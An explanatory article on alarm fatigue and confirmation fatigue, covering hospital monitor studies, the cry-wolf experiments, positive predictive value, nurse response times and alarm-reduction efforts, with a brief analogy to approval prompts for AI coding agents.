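# Alarm fatigue and confirmation fatigue: how safety prompts stop protecting people

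## What a safety prompt does and how it can stop working

A safety prompt is any alarm, alert, warning or approval request that interrupts a person so they can prevent harm. A bedside monitor sounds when a patient's blood oxygen drops. Prescribing software shows an alert when a doctor orders two drugs that interact badly, and a browser shows a warning before it opens a suspicious website. An AI agent, a program in which a language model carries out tasks by running commands and editing files, may stop and show an approval prompt, which is a request for permission to take a specific action.

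Prompts like these lose their effect when most of them turn out to be empty. People silence them, click them away or approve them without reading. In hospitals the name for this is alarm fatigue, meaning slower or absent response to alarms after exposure to many that needed no action. When the prompts are on-screen drug alerts, the usual term is alert fatigue. Confirmation fatigue is the counterpart for approval requests: a person approves them with less and less scrutiny because they come often. (Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and others say "approval fatigue".)

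A prompt prevents harm only if a detector fires and a person notices the prompt, judges that the problem is real and needs a response, and then acts. Writing on alarm design in 1994, Stanton argued for defining an alarm within a model of the whole system, including the human operator. For example, if a detector catches 99 of every 100 emergencies but a nurse answers a random half of its alarms, about 50 of the 100 patients get help.

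### Why an accurate detector can give mostly false alarms

A false alarm is an alarm for a condition that is not present. A non-actionable alarm calls for no response. Non-actionable alarms include false alarms and also true alarms for conditions that need no treatment, such as a heart rate that crosses the limit for a few seconds and recovers without help. Paine, Goel and colleagues call these true but unneeded alarms "nuisance" alarms in *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions*.

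Two numbers describe the detector. Sensitivity is the share of real cases in which it fires, and specificity is the share of harmless cases in which it stays silent. Neither number answers the question that matters to the person who hears the alarm, which is how likely the problem is, given that the alarm has sounded. That probability is the positive predictive value, the share of prompts that point to a real problem. It depends on the detector and also on the base rate, which is how common the condition is:

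positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

Suppose a condition is present in 1 of every 200 checks, and a detector for it has a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 95%. Over 20,000 checks, the condition occurs 100 times and the detector fires for 99 of them. It also fires in 5% of the 19,900 checks where the condition is absent, which makes 995 false alarms. Most people would call this a good detector, but only 99 of its 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, are true.

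The share of alarms that are true can fall further even if the detector doesn't change. If the condition is ten times rarer, at 1 in 2,000 checks, only about 1% of alarms are true. A more sensitive threshold also lowers the share. Suppose the condition occurs in 1 in 200 checks, as before, and the hospital resets the detector to catch 99.9% of real cases, which reduces specificity to 90%. In 20,000 checks, the detector now finds one more case on average but raises 995 more false alarms, and just under 5% of its alarms are true. Moving the threshold the other way, to a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, raises the share to 31%, but the detector then misses ten cases instead of one.

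Designers tend to choose the sensitive setting. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, attribute this to a common assumption that a miss does more harm than a false alarm. *Correlating data from different sensors to increase the positive predictive value* (2012) adds the fear of legal liability in medicine. But even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often have a low positive predictive value, as Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) point out in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*. The 9% in the example is realistic. In one hospital study, 88.8% of the heart-rhythm alarms that reviewers checked were false.

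Reducing the number of alarms can make them more accurate, but it can also leave some problems without any warning. *Development of Machine Learning Systems to Predict Cancer-Related Symptoms* (2025) simulated a system that raised an alarm for each symptom before 10% of treatments. For nausea, which got worse after 9.2% of treatments, 28.5% of the alarms were right, and they caught 34.5% of the cases. Across nine symptoms, however, the system raised an alarm before more than a third of treatments. Using a single risk threshold for all nine reduced the combined rate to 10% and increased the share of alarms that were right for seven of them, but the system would never have warned of nausea.

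An approval prompt can be worse than any of these detectors. If it appears for every command of some type, it doesn't separate the harmful commands of that type from the harmless ones, so its positive predictive value is the base rate. For example, if 1 in 200 of those commands would do damage, only 1 in 200 prompts comes before a damaging command.

### Three explanations for why people stop responding

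Showing that people ignore prompts is much easier than explaining why. The 2025 scoping review *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* tried to produce a single definition of alarm fatigue but had difficulty because many publications described it only loosely or not at all. The descriptions mix sensory overload, desensitization and skepticism about the alarm system. These are different conditions, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

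Habituation is the weakening of a response to a stimulus that is repeated without consequence. It makes a safety prompt fail because the person stops noticing the sound or the dialog box, without ever deciding to ignore it.

Reasoned discounting breaks the chain at the point of judgment. The person notices the prompt but discounts it, having learned that most prompts don't signal a real problem. This can be sensible. If 9% of alarms are true and there is no way to check them, responding is worthwhile only when a missed problem does more than about ten times as much harm as an unnecessary response. A missed cardiac arrest clearly does, but a missed reminder for a routine test may not. "Fatigue" is a poor word for this, since a fully rested person would do the same.

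Overload means that a person does not have time to check each prompt. They would look into it, and may believe it matters, but they have other work that cannot wait.

Hospital staff describe more than one of these at once. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), they blamed irrelevant alerts, time pressure and too much information. Some said useless alerts tired them less because they had stopped relying on them, so discounting may take hardly any effort once it is complete. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) treated overload and desensitization as competing explanations. Alert fatigue should increase with the amount and complexity of a clinician's work if overload causes it, and with repeated exposure to the same alert if desensitization does.

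Another way to separate them is to change the number of prompts and their accuracy independently.

| Explanation | Fewer prompts, no more accurate | More accurate prompts, no fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Response recovers | Little change if repetition alone dulls attention; some recovery if real problems revive it |
| Reasoned discounting | No change | Response rises |
| Overload | Response recovers as time frees up | No gain, and perhaps a loss, because real problems take longer to deal with |

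Real reforms rarely change only one factor. A stricter threshold usually both lowers the number of alarms and raises their accuracy, so a better response afterwards is consistent with every row of the table. Raw response rates don't identify the cause either. Anthropic has reported that users approve 93% of the permission requests from its coding agent, which could come from inattention, hurry, or a correct belief that nearly all the requests are harmless.

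### The "cry wolf" experiments

The term "cry wolf" comes from the fable of the shepherd boy whose neighbors stop coming when he shouts because his earlier alarms were false. In the early 1980s, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz made this response a subject of laboratory research, calling it the "false alarm effect". His experiments began with a simple threat and progressed to situations in which fear, protective behavior and performance on other tasks interacted.

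Later researchers measured how often people respond to alarms. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with cockpit alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, answering roughly a quarter of them when a quarter were true. The rest answered all or none. In his dissertation on the experiment, *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, Bliss (1993) also found that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task modestly changed response rates.

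Matching is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones, even though it looks reasonable. If 25% of alarms are true and the person answers a random 25%, the decision is right 62.5% of the time. Ignoring every alarm would be right 75% of the time, and if a missed alarm could do great harm, the person should answer every one. So the students responded to the alarms' accuracy, as reasoned discounting predicts, but they did not reason especially well.

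Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested a wider range of positive predictive values, from 0.1 to 0.9. Their participants ran a simulated chemical plant and decided whether to rework containers that an alarm had flagged, while also doing mental arithmetic. The detector always had a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 40%, so the predictive value changed only with the base rate of bad containers.

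In the first experiment, 56 students responded to alarms without being able to check whether they were true. By the second half, participants answered about 16% of alarms when one in ten was true, and nearly all of them when seven or nine in ten were. Of the 35 people whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them. Repetition alone cannot explain these differences, because the group with the most accurate alarms responded more than the group with the least accurate, despite hearing more alarms. Based on the detector's stated properties, the first group heard more than 70 alarms per 100 containers and the second about 42.

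In the second experiment, participants could also check an alarm by opening a display that showed the container's true state, which took about eight seconds away from the arithmetic. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when nine in ten alarms were false, most people checked nearly all of them, and no one ignored 90% or more. But checking reduced how much arithmetic they did. In the groups whose alarms were true half the time or less, participants completed about 61 arithmetic orders on average, compared with 75 when checking was impossible. A third experiment nearly doubled the time each check took, which made little difference.

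The effect returned in the fourth experiment, which gave participants another task to do at the same time. When only one alarm in ten was true, they ignored most alarms even though they could still check them. This fits the overload explanation and suggests that overload and discounting work together, with busy people relying on how likely an alarm is to be true. However, the experiments provide little evidence about slow habituation. Unlike a nurse who has heard the same tone for years, participants worked in main blocks of about 13 minutes each and knew the detector's accuracy because the researchers had told them.

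The evidence is thinner outside the control room. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes an experiment in which participants received advice on whether to salt roads against ice. They followed the advice less often when 68% of the salting recommendations were false alarms (38 of 56) than when 64% were (29 of 45). The effect was moderate, and the group with less accurate advice also received more recommendations to salt, so either difference could explain the result.

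### Compliance and reliance

These response rates all measure what people do when an alarm sounds, but a detector also affects behavior while it is silent. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, Meyer (2001) found that students adjusted only partly to how valid a warning was and kept responding to worthless warnings throughout the experiment. He suggested from these results that trust in a warning system has two dimensions: compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, and reliance, which is doing nothing when it is silent. He developed this distinction further in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*.

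In principle, false alarms should weaken compliance, and misses should weaken reliance. In the worked example above, the detector is wrong ten times out of eleven when it sounds an alarm, but only once in 18,906 checks when it stays silent. A person could sensibly doubt every alarm from this detector and still trust it completely when it is silent.

Studies disagree about whether people keep the two apart. Manzey and colleagues found that they do, since false alarms left their participants' trust in silence intact. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found otherwise. They had 32 students steer a cursor while watching a hard-to-read gauge, and gave one group a detector that never missed a failure but raised 32 false alarms in 80 trials. This group steered worse even before any alarm had sounded, apparently because they were watching the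 gauge themselves. The detector sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, an extreme rate, and silence that rare may not reassure anyone. Misses, by contrast, seemed to hurt only reliance.

Wickens and Colcombe found that as false alerts increased, student pilots complied less but did better at the flying task. They concluded that designers can justify a fairly high false alarm rate because missed hazards are so serious. That conclusion holds only while people still check the alarms eventually. It is dangerous when someone dismisses each alarm as probably false but still relies on silence as proof that nothing is wrong.

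## Hospital monitors: how many alarms sound and how many matter

In March 2013, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in the medical center's five adult intensive care units. The study included all 461 patients treated in the units' 77 beds that month. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) reported 2,558,760 alarms in 31 days.

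About 1.15 million of these were arrhythmia alarms, which signal an abnormal heart rhythm. Another 613,000 went off because a vital sign, such as heart rate or blood pressure, had crossed a limit. The remaining 792,000 were technical alarms for problems such as a noisy signal or a disconnected wire. Most alarms appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. That comes to 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes for each patient. (This counts only the 66 beds in use on an average day. Spread over all 77, the figure would be 160.)

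Earlier researchers had counted only audible alarms, but Drew and colleagues included silent ones because nurses notice them and have to decide whether to act. A silent message can also be the first sign of a bigger problem. If the signal from the heart electrodes stays noisy for long enough, the monitor stops checking for dangerous rhythms and sounds an alarm to announce this. If a nurse silences that alarm as one more equipment fault, a quiet monitor no longer means that the patient's heart is fine.

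### Checking which alarms were false

Four nurse scientists then judged whether individual alarms were true, for six types of arrhythmia alarm that the hospital considered important enough to make audible. For each alarm, they looked at ten seconds of the electrocardiogram (ECG), the recording of the heart's electrical activity, in all seven available leads. A lead is one view of that activity, and the bedside screen showed only two of the seven. The nurses could also check the patient's blood pressure and blood oxygen traces.

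They followed written rules. An alarm for asystole (a stopped heart) counted as true if the pressure in the arteries fell to near zero at the same moment or if the medical record showed a cardiac arrest. It counted as false if a heartbeat was visible in any lead or if the oxygen sensor was still picking up a matching pulse. To test the method, pairs of nurses rated the same 300 randomly chosen alarms, and they agreed on 95%.

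| Alarm | What it signals | Alarms checked | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asystole | The heart has stopped | 792 | 67.0% |
| Ventricular fibrillation | The lower chambers quiver instead of pumping | 158 | 32.3% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | Six or more fast beats in a row from the lower chambers | 3,861 | 86.8% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | Six or more beats from the lower chambers at 50 to 100 per minute | 4,361 | 94.8% |
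| Pause | No beat for three seconds | 2,239 | 87.7% |
| Ventricular bradycardia | Three or more slow beats from the lower chambers | 1,260 | 96.7% |
| All six | | 12,671 | 88.8% |

The positive predictive value for the six types together was about 11%, but it varied widely by type. Two out of three ventricular fibrillation alarms were true, compared with about one in thirty ventricular bradycardia alarms.

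The 88.8% false-alarm rate covers only the six alarm types, which made up about 1% of the month's arrhythmia alarms and 3% of the audible ones. UCSF's press release, *Hospital Logs Staggering 2.5 Million Alarms in Just a Month*, wrongly applied the percentage to all 1,154,201 arrhythmia alarms. One patient set off 5,725 (45%) of the 12,671 alarms that the nurses checked, but even if all of those were false, about 80% of the checked alarms from other patients were false too.

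### True alarms that need no treatment

Ventricular tachycardia alarms show how often a true alarm is non-actionable. The nurses judged 502 of these alarms to be true, but 334 came from one patient whose implanted device stopped every episode. Under the treatment guideline, episodes shorter than 30 seconds did not call for drugs to correct the rhythm. Only 12 of the remaining 168 episodes lasted at least 30 seconds, so 93% did not need treatment. Of all the ventricular tachycardia alarms, true and false, roughly 1 in 300 were for a true episode that lasted at least 30 seconds.

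But those 12 alarms were for cardiac arrests in six patients, five of whom died. A 30-second alarm delay would have wasted half a minute of each arrest, and Drew and colleagues rejected that option as too extreme. They suggested that manufacturers let hospitals set a 10-second delay, which would have removed 85% of the true alarms.

Researchers can call an alarm "non-actionable" once the episode is over, but a nurse who hears it doesn't yet know whether an abnormal heart rhythm will stop in five seconds or kill the patient. Going to look may be the right response even if the patient turns out to need nothing.

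The alarm for accelerated ventricular rhythm is an easier case, because the hospital could have known in advance that it was useless. The guideline recommended no treatment for this rhythm, so all 4,361 alarms were non-actionable, including the 224 true ones. None of them accompanied a cardiac arrest. UCSF had changed the manufacturer's default from a silent text message to an audible warning. After the study, the hospital made the alarm silent again, which the researchers expected to remove more than 4,000 audible alarms a month.

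The most common alarm, with 854,901 in the month, was for premature ventricular contractions, which are extra heartbeats. In the late 1960s, doctors believed that these beats led to deadly rhythms. Hospitals told nurses to treat them with drugs, and manufacturers built alarms to identify patients for treatment. A clinical trial published in 1989 then found that more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo. This removed the original reason for the alarm, but monitors were still detecting the beats 24 years later. UCSF showed these alarms only as text. Drew and colleagues did not want to drop them entirely, because extra beats can warn of a lethal rhythm in patients who take certain drugs. They proposed an alarm that would combine the beats with a second sign of that danger.

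### Why the monitors sound so often

Some alarms come from limits that don't fit the patient. One patient had persistent atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that starts in the upper chambers of the heart, and an average heart rate of 130 to 135 beats per minute. The hospital's limit was 130. Over six days the monitor produced 15,433 alarms for the high heart rate and 15,296 for the fibrillation, a combined 211 an hour. A nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and switched the fibrillation alarm to a silent message, but nobody did. The manufacturer's defaults were 150 and a silent message, so the hospital's own choices had produced most of these alarms.

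Drew and colleagues argued that the monitor should sound for atrial fibrillation only when it starts or stops, since that is when a nurse needs to assess the patient. They also suggested that the monitor display an option to change the alarm limit after many repeated alarms, which they thought would work better than relying on busy people to remember to do so.

Other alarms occur because the monitor miscounts heartbeats. Each beat produces a spike in the ECG, and the monitor ignores spikes below a certain height. Severe obesity, fluid around the heart and some conduction problems can make the spikes small in some leads. The monitor then misses beats and sounds an alarm for a slow or stopped heart. The patient with 5,725 alarms had small spikes in six leads but a large enough spike in the seventh. Software that used all seven leads could have avoided most of these errors, because a heartbeat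 was visible in at least one lead in 91% of the false asystole alarms and 94% of the false pause alarms.

The monitor needs a cutoff because without one it could count small waves from the upper chambers as heartbeats after the lower chambers had stopped. The American standard sets the minimum at 0.15 millivolts for this reason. But manufacturers use higher cutoffs, such as 0.5 millivolts, and may require the spike to reach that height in more than one lead. These stricter requirements protect against a missed arrest but cause many false alarms for arrest.

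The shape of a heartbeat on the monitor can also cause a false alarm. A pacemaker, or a block in the heart's electrical pathways, widens the spike on the trace, so the software can misclassify an ordinary beat as a ventricular rhythm. The monitors had a special mode for patients with pacemakers, but staff had turned it on for only a third of those patients.

Movement also causes false alarms. When a patient brushes their teeth, six ECG leads can look just like ventricular tachycardia while the seventh shows a normal heartbeat. If that normal lead isn't one of the two on the screen, even a nurse who checks the trace may believe the alarm. Worn-out electrodes mattered less than the researchers expected, with poor signal quality in only 9% of the false alarms.

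Finally, some alarms respond to very brief changes. One of the five units monitored the ST segment, a part of the ECG that shifts when the heart muscle isn't getting enough blood. A patient changing position in bed can also set off an ST alarm. A shift has to last at least a minute to count as a sign of reduced blood flow, but 91% of the unit's 6,196 ST alarms were shorter. Delaying the alarm by one minute would have removed nearly all of the ST alarms.

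GE Healthcare, which made the monitors, paid for the study. The funding doesn't seem to have softened the findings, since many of the proposed remedies are changes to monitors like GE's. The study shows what caused the alarms but didn't test the remedies, which is a greater weakness. Drew and colleagues noted that earlier research on alarm delays had not measured what happened to patients.

### Where "72% to 99% of alarms are false" comes from

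Articles about alarm fatigue often say that 72% to 99% of alarms are false. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Why alarm fatigue is dangerous for nurses and patients*, for example, gives this as the reason nurses miss alarms. But the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, used a similar range, 85% to 99%, as an estimate of how many alarms need no clinical intervention. Its alert to hospitals, *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013), credited the estimate to a 2011 publication by the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation. The alert's examples include limits set too tight, which produce true but unneeded alarms, and dried-out electrodes, which produce false ones.

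Publications differ in how they describe alarms that don't matter and in the low end of their estimates. Jacques and Williams (2016), in *Reducing the Safety Hazards of Monitor Alert and Alarm Fatigue*, wrote that 80% to 99% of ECG monitor alarms are "false or clinically insignificant". The review *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* gives a range of 85% to 99%, with nearly the same wording. *Nurses' Perceptions and Practices Toward Clinical Alarms* gives 86% to 99.5% and describes the alarms only as "false".

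The upper end of these ranges is much more plausible for non-actionable alarms than for false ones. In the UCSF data, 87% of ventricular tachycardia alarms were false, but more than 99% failed the 30-second test for treatment. Better signal processing can remove false alarms, but a perfectly accurate monitor would still sound for every brief, harmless episode unless the hospital configured it not to. Because the ranges combine results from several studies, a hospital cannot use them to determine what share of its own alarms is false or non-actionable.

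### The record of harm

The Joint Commission's alert described a 60-year-old man who went into intensive care in 2010 with a head injury from a falling tree branch. His heart rate rose and his blood oxygen fell, and both changes set off alarms. Staff responded an hour later, when another alarm signaled that he had stopped breathing. By then he had irreversible brain damage, and he died after doctors removed life support several days later.

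Drew and colleagues described another death that drew press attention in 2010. The patient's monitor had sounded several low-heart-rate alarms before a cardiac arrest, and no one working on the unit that day remembered hearing them. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the federal agency that investigated, took this as a sign of alarm fatigue.

Between January 2009 and June 2012, the Joint Commission received reports of 98 alarm-related events. Eighty were fatal, 13 caused permanent loss of function, and five led to extra care or a longer stay. An event could have several causes. Staff had inappropriately turned off alarm signals in 36 events, the alarm system was absent or inadequate in 30, the alarm was not audible everywhere it needed to be in 25, and the settings were wrong in 21. The Joint Commission called alarm fatigue the most common contributing factor but didn't say how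 many events involved it. Some of the causes it did count are clearly different problems, because staff can't grow tired of alarms that are absent or inaudible.

These reports cannot give a rate, which would require a full count of events and of monitored patients. Hospitals send in most reports voluntarily, and the Joint Commission warned that they represent only a small proportion of actual events and support no conclusions about frequency or trends. The figures also don't mean that four out of five missed alarms are fatal, because a hospital is presumably far more likely to report a death than a missed alarm that did no harm.

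A separate database at the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, contained 566 reports of alarm-related deaths from January 2005 to June 2010. Industry experts considered that an undercount as well. The two totals can't be added because their periods overlap and the same death could appear in both.

In the UCSF study, 17 of the 461 patients had a cardiac or respiratory arrest, and the monitors sounded several alarms before every one. In those cases, at least, the danger was that someone might fail to pick out the important alarms from among the 187 a day.

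### What hospitals have to do about it

The Joint Commission set a goal for hospitals in 2003 and 2004 that covered alarm maintenance, testing, settings and volume. It retired the goal in 2005 because it felt the issue had received enough attention. The problem returned, and in 2012 the organization surveyed the field. Seventy percent of respondents believed that alarms were effectively managed, but fewer than half had an organization-wide process for managing them.

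The Joint Commission's *Alarm system safety* (2013) set out two phases for the new goal, which took effect in January 2014. Hospital leaders had to make alarm safety a priority by July 2014 and identify the most important alarms during that year. By January 2016, hospitals also had to train staff and have written policies for those alarms, covering appropriate settings, when staff could disable an alarm, and who had the authority to change its limits. The goal generally did not cover alerts from the software that doctors use to order drugs.

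In January 2026 the Joint Commission (2025) replaced its National Patient Safety Goals with National Performance Goals. OR Manager's *Joint Commission releases National Performance Goal briefs* (2025) reported that the change introduced no new requirements. The Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025) keep the two central alarm duties in almost the same words. Hospitals must identify their most important alarms and have policies for managing them. The items on leadership and staff training no longer appear under the alarm goal. Neither version limits the number of alarms or requires hospitals to measure how many are false, so a hospital can comply without reducing the number of alarms its nurses hear.

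## Nurses' responses to alarms and what happened when hospitals cut them

Monitors log every alarm, but not whether a nurse came. To find out whether alarms that need no action slow nurses down, researchers at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia put cameras in patients' rooms and filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 children, for a total of 210 hours (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015, *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*).

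Half of the children were in intensive care with heart or lung failure, and the other half were on a general ward. Up to six cameras in each room recorded the monitor screen, the child, and every door and window through which staff could look in. The researchers matched the video to the monitor's time-stamped log. After the first few sessions, a research assistant judged each alarm and a doctor checked the judgment. An alarm counted as actionable if it was accurate and led, or should have led, to treatment or a bedside consultation with another clinician.

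By this standard, 12.9% of the alarms about patients' conditions were actionable in intensive care and 1.0% on the ward. In intensive care, 76% of these alarms were accurate, so most of the non-actionable ones were true alarms that needed no treatment. On the ward, only 39% were accurate. Of the ward's 266 heart rate alarms, 87% were accurate, but none required action.

### How quickly nurses came

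Bonafide and colleagues measured the time from the start of an alarm until the nurse entered the room or looked in through a door or window. They timed only alarms that could have signaled a life-threatening problem, and only when no clinician was already in the room. The median time was 3.3 minutes in intensive care and 9.8 minutes on the ward. Most alarms sent a text message to the nurse's phone, but it contained only the room number and the word "monitor", so the nurse couldn't tell from it whether the problem was a stopped heart or a loose sensor.

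For each alarm, the researchers then counted how many non-actionable alarms the same patient had set off in the previous two hours.

| Setting | Non-actionable alarms in previous two hours | Alarms timed | Half answered within | Three-quarters answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0–29 | 70 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min |
| Intensive care | 30–79 | 122 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min |
| Intensive care | 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 min | 28.4 min |
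| Ward | 0–29 | 159 | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| Ward | 30–79 | 211 | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| Ward | 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

In intensive care, nurses' median response time was ten times as long after 80 or more useless alarms as after fewer than 30, though the figure for 80 or more comes from only 27 alarms. On the ward, the median hardly changed, but the slowest responses became much slower. A statistical model fitted to the same data showed ward response times rising more steadily, from 7.7 to 15.6 minutes.

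Alarm fatigue would produce this pattern, but so could other things. The sample was too small to adjust for how busy the nurses were or how sick the children were. The count also covered alarms from the same child, so a nurse may have learned that this child's alarms meant nothing and reasonably discounted them, without paying less attention to alarms in general.

Slow responses could also cause non-actionable alarms rather than result from them. A loose sensor can keep setting off alarms until someone fixes it, so a nurse who is slow to arrive for any reason will tend to get more non-actionable alarms. Bonafide and colleagues said only that alarm fatigue could explain their result, and they recommended that a larger study take workload into account.

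### A larger study found no effect of recent alarms

The team filmed again between July 2014 and November 2015, recording 551 hours of care for 100 children on a medical unit. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reported that 50 of the 11,745 alarms, or about 0.4%, were actionable. The researchers could now adjust for other influences, and they no longer found the effect that had prompted the study, in which the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours changed how fast nurses responded.

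Other circumstances made a large difference. The figures below are median response times estimated by the researchers' model.

| Circumstance | Response time | Response time otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm was for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 min | 10.4 min |
| The nurse had only one patient | 3.5 min | 10.6 min |
| The nurse had less than a year's experience | 4.4 min | 8.8 min |
| The child was on the complex care service | 5.3 min | 11.1 min |
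| An earlier alarm for the child had needed intervention | 5.5 min | 10.7 min |
| No family member was in the room | 6.3 min | 11.7 min |

Nurses seem mostly to have responded according to how likely they thought an alarm was to matter. They responded faster to the most dangerous type of alarm, to children with complicated conditions, and to children whose earlier alarms had been real. Bonafide's team proposed that nurses use rules of thumb to judge the probability that an alarm signals a life-threatening problem. Nurses with one patient also responded faster, but that seems to fit overload better, since a nurse with several patients is more often busy with another child.

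The results don't rule out alarm fatigue that develops over a longer time, because a two-hour count of recent alarms would miss changes that take months. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* reports that response times got a little longer with each hour of a nurse's shift. Tiredness could cause this, as could a growing list of unfinished tasks or a gradual loss of sensitivity to alarms. Nurses in their first year may be faster because they are more cautious, or because they haven't yet heard years of useless alarms.

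The effect of family is also hard to interpret. Nurses may wait longer when a parent is there because the parent can call for help. But in a neonatal intensive care unit with private rooms, many nurses reported that they respond faster when parents are in the room (Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues, 2017, *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*).

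### When a slow response is reasonable

According to the hospital's summary, nurses responded to actionable alarms in under one minute on average, compared with about seven minutes for alarms in general. Bonafide told HealthDay (2017) that the nurses' "intuition was correct". None of the 100 children came to harm because of a delay.

Rushing to every alarm also disrupts other care. A nurse at the Philadelphia hospital told WHYY's *Beep, beep, beep* that she has to start over if an alarm sounds while she is calculating and drawing up medication. Marjorie Funk, a professor of nursing at Yale, told HealthDay that alarms for serious events sound different and nurses answer them immediately, but that for other alarms a nurse can finish caring for one patient before going to the next, or ask a colleague to go.

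For *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019), researchers followed nurses for two-hour periods and asked them to think aloud. The nurses' most common reason for not responding to an alarm was that something about the patient's situation reassured them. They judged that an intervention was necessary in only 14 of their responses (7%).

The evidence that nurses can safely pick out the important alarms is limited. The Philadelphia study had only 50 actionable alarms. Even if none of them ended badly, the true rate of bad outcomes could be as high as about 6% (the upper 95% confidence limit).

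The definition of "actionable" may also make fast responses look better. Suppose a child's oxygen level drops for three minutes. A nurse who arrives after 30 seconds may give oxygen, which makes the alarm count as actionable. If the nurse arrives after ten minutes, the child has already recovered, and reviewers may decide that the same alarm required no treatment. The 2015 study's definition included alarms that should have led to treatment, so careful reviewers could catch some of these cases, but probably not all.

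Nurses elsewhere haven't always responded so quickly to serious alarms. Paine and colleagues' systematic review lists a study by Varpio (2012) in which 41% of crisis alarms on a children's ward got no response within a minute, compared with 70% of all alarms, so staff did favor the crisis alarms.

WHYY also told the story of Alex Kennedy, who was born at 27 weeks and spent three months in the Philadelphia hospital's neonatal intensive care unit. His parents had become used to nurses telling them that the alarms were nothing. One day his oxygen level fell below 30% while formula came out of his nose and mouth. His parents called for help, and the nurses first answered that it was okay. The parents had to insist. The nurses' guess was reasonable given how many empty alarms they had heard, but Alex was choking. (He recovered, and was a healthy six-year-old when his father told the story.)

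### What the reviews add

Paine and colleagues found 32 studies published from 1980 to April 2015. Researchers observed alarms in 24 of them and tried to reduce alarms in the other eight. One of the 24 was the 2015 video study, which Bonafide and Paine had both worked on. The share of actionable alarms ranged from less than 1% to 36%. It was 20% to 36% on adult wards and 1% on the only children's ward with a figure, the one in Philadelphia. Definitions and methods varied so much that the reviewers didn't try to calculate an average.

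Only two of the studies, the 2015 video study and one by Voepel-Lewis and colleagues (2013), examined whether nurses respond more slowly when there are more alarms. The 2013 study timed responses to low-oxygen alarms on an adult ward. Nurses took 57.6 seconds on average for the quarter of patients with the most alarms and between 42 and 46 seconds for patients with fewer. But exposure to false alarms made no difference to response times, which suggests that the nurses were short of time rather than that they had stopped believing the alarms.

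By contrast, in a 2003 study by Billinghurst on a cardiac unit, nurses responded more slowly when a smaller share of their alarms was valid, as we would expect if they were reasonably discounting unreliable alarms. But those nurses also had sicker patients, so they may have responded more slowly because they had more to do.

More recent work mostly adds detail about the burden on nurses. *Evaluation of the sensory environment in a large tertiary ICU* (2023) counted 600,452 monitor alarms in 31 days, and its audit found that staff acted on 5% of them. According to *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, responding to alarms takes 35% of an intensive care nurse's working time. If that is right, useless alarms harm patients even when nurses answer every one, because answering them takes time away from other care.

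*Alarm Fatigue and Missed Nursing Care Among Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care* (2026) surveyed 175 nurses and found that those with more alarm fatigue also reported more reasons for missed care. The association was weak, and the nurses reported both at a single point in time, so an overstretched unit could easily have caused both the fatigue and the reasons for missed care.

### Changing the default settings

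Hospitals can remove many alarms quickly by changing the settings that apply to every patient. At Boston Medical Center, Whalen and colleagues (2014) widened the default limits on monitors for cardiac patients and changed the priority levels of some alarms. The unit had 89% fewer audible alarms after the change than before. Paine and colleagues report that adverse events did not increase.

A cut that large could make the remaining alarms much more likely to be actionable. If 5 of every 100 alarms are actionable and the hospital removes 89 of the 95 useless ones, then 5 of the remaining 11, or nearly half, are actionable. But a before-and-after comparison on one unit can't show that the hospital removed only useless alarms. Deaths and cardiac arrests are rare enough that a small increase in missed emergencies would be hard to detect.

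The case for cutting alarms is that nurses will respond better to the ones that remain. Paine and colleagues list eight studies that tried to reduce alarms and nine that addressed response time, but no study is in both groups. So the Boston result shows that a hospital can make a unit much quieter, but not whether its nurses then responded faster.

A randomized trial by Rheineck-Leyssius (1997) shows how cutting alarms can do harm. In a surgical recovery room, monitors for one group of patients sounded when blood oxygen fell below the standard limit of 90%, and monitors for the other group sounded only below 85%. The lower limit reduced alarms by 61%, but true low oxygen lasting more than a minute became more common, at 6% compared with 2%. Some of the alarms between 85% and 90% had apparently been prompting staff to act before the problem got worse.

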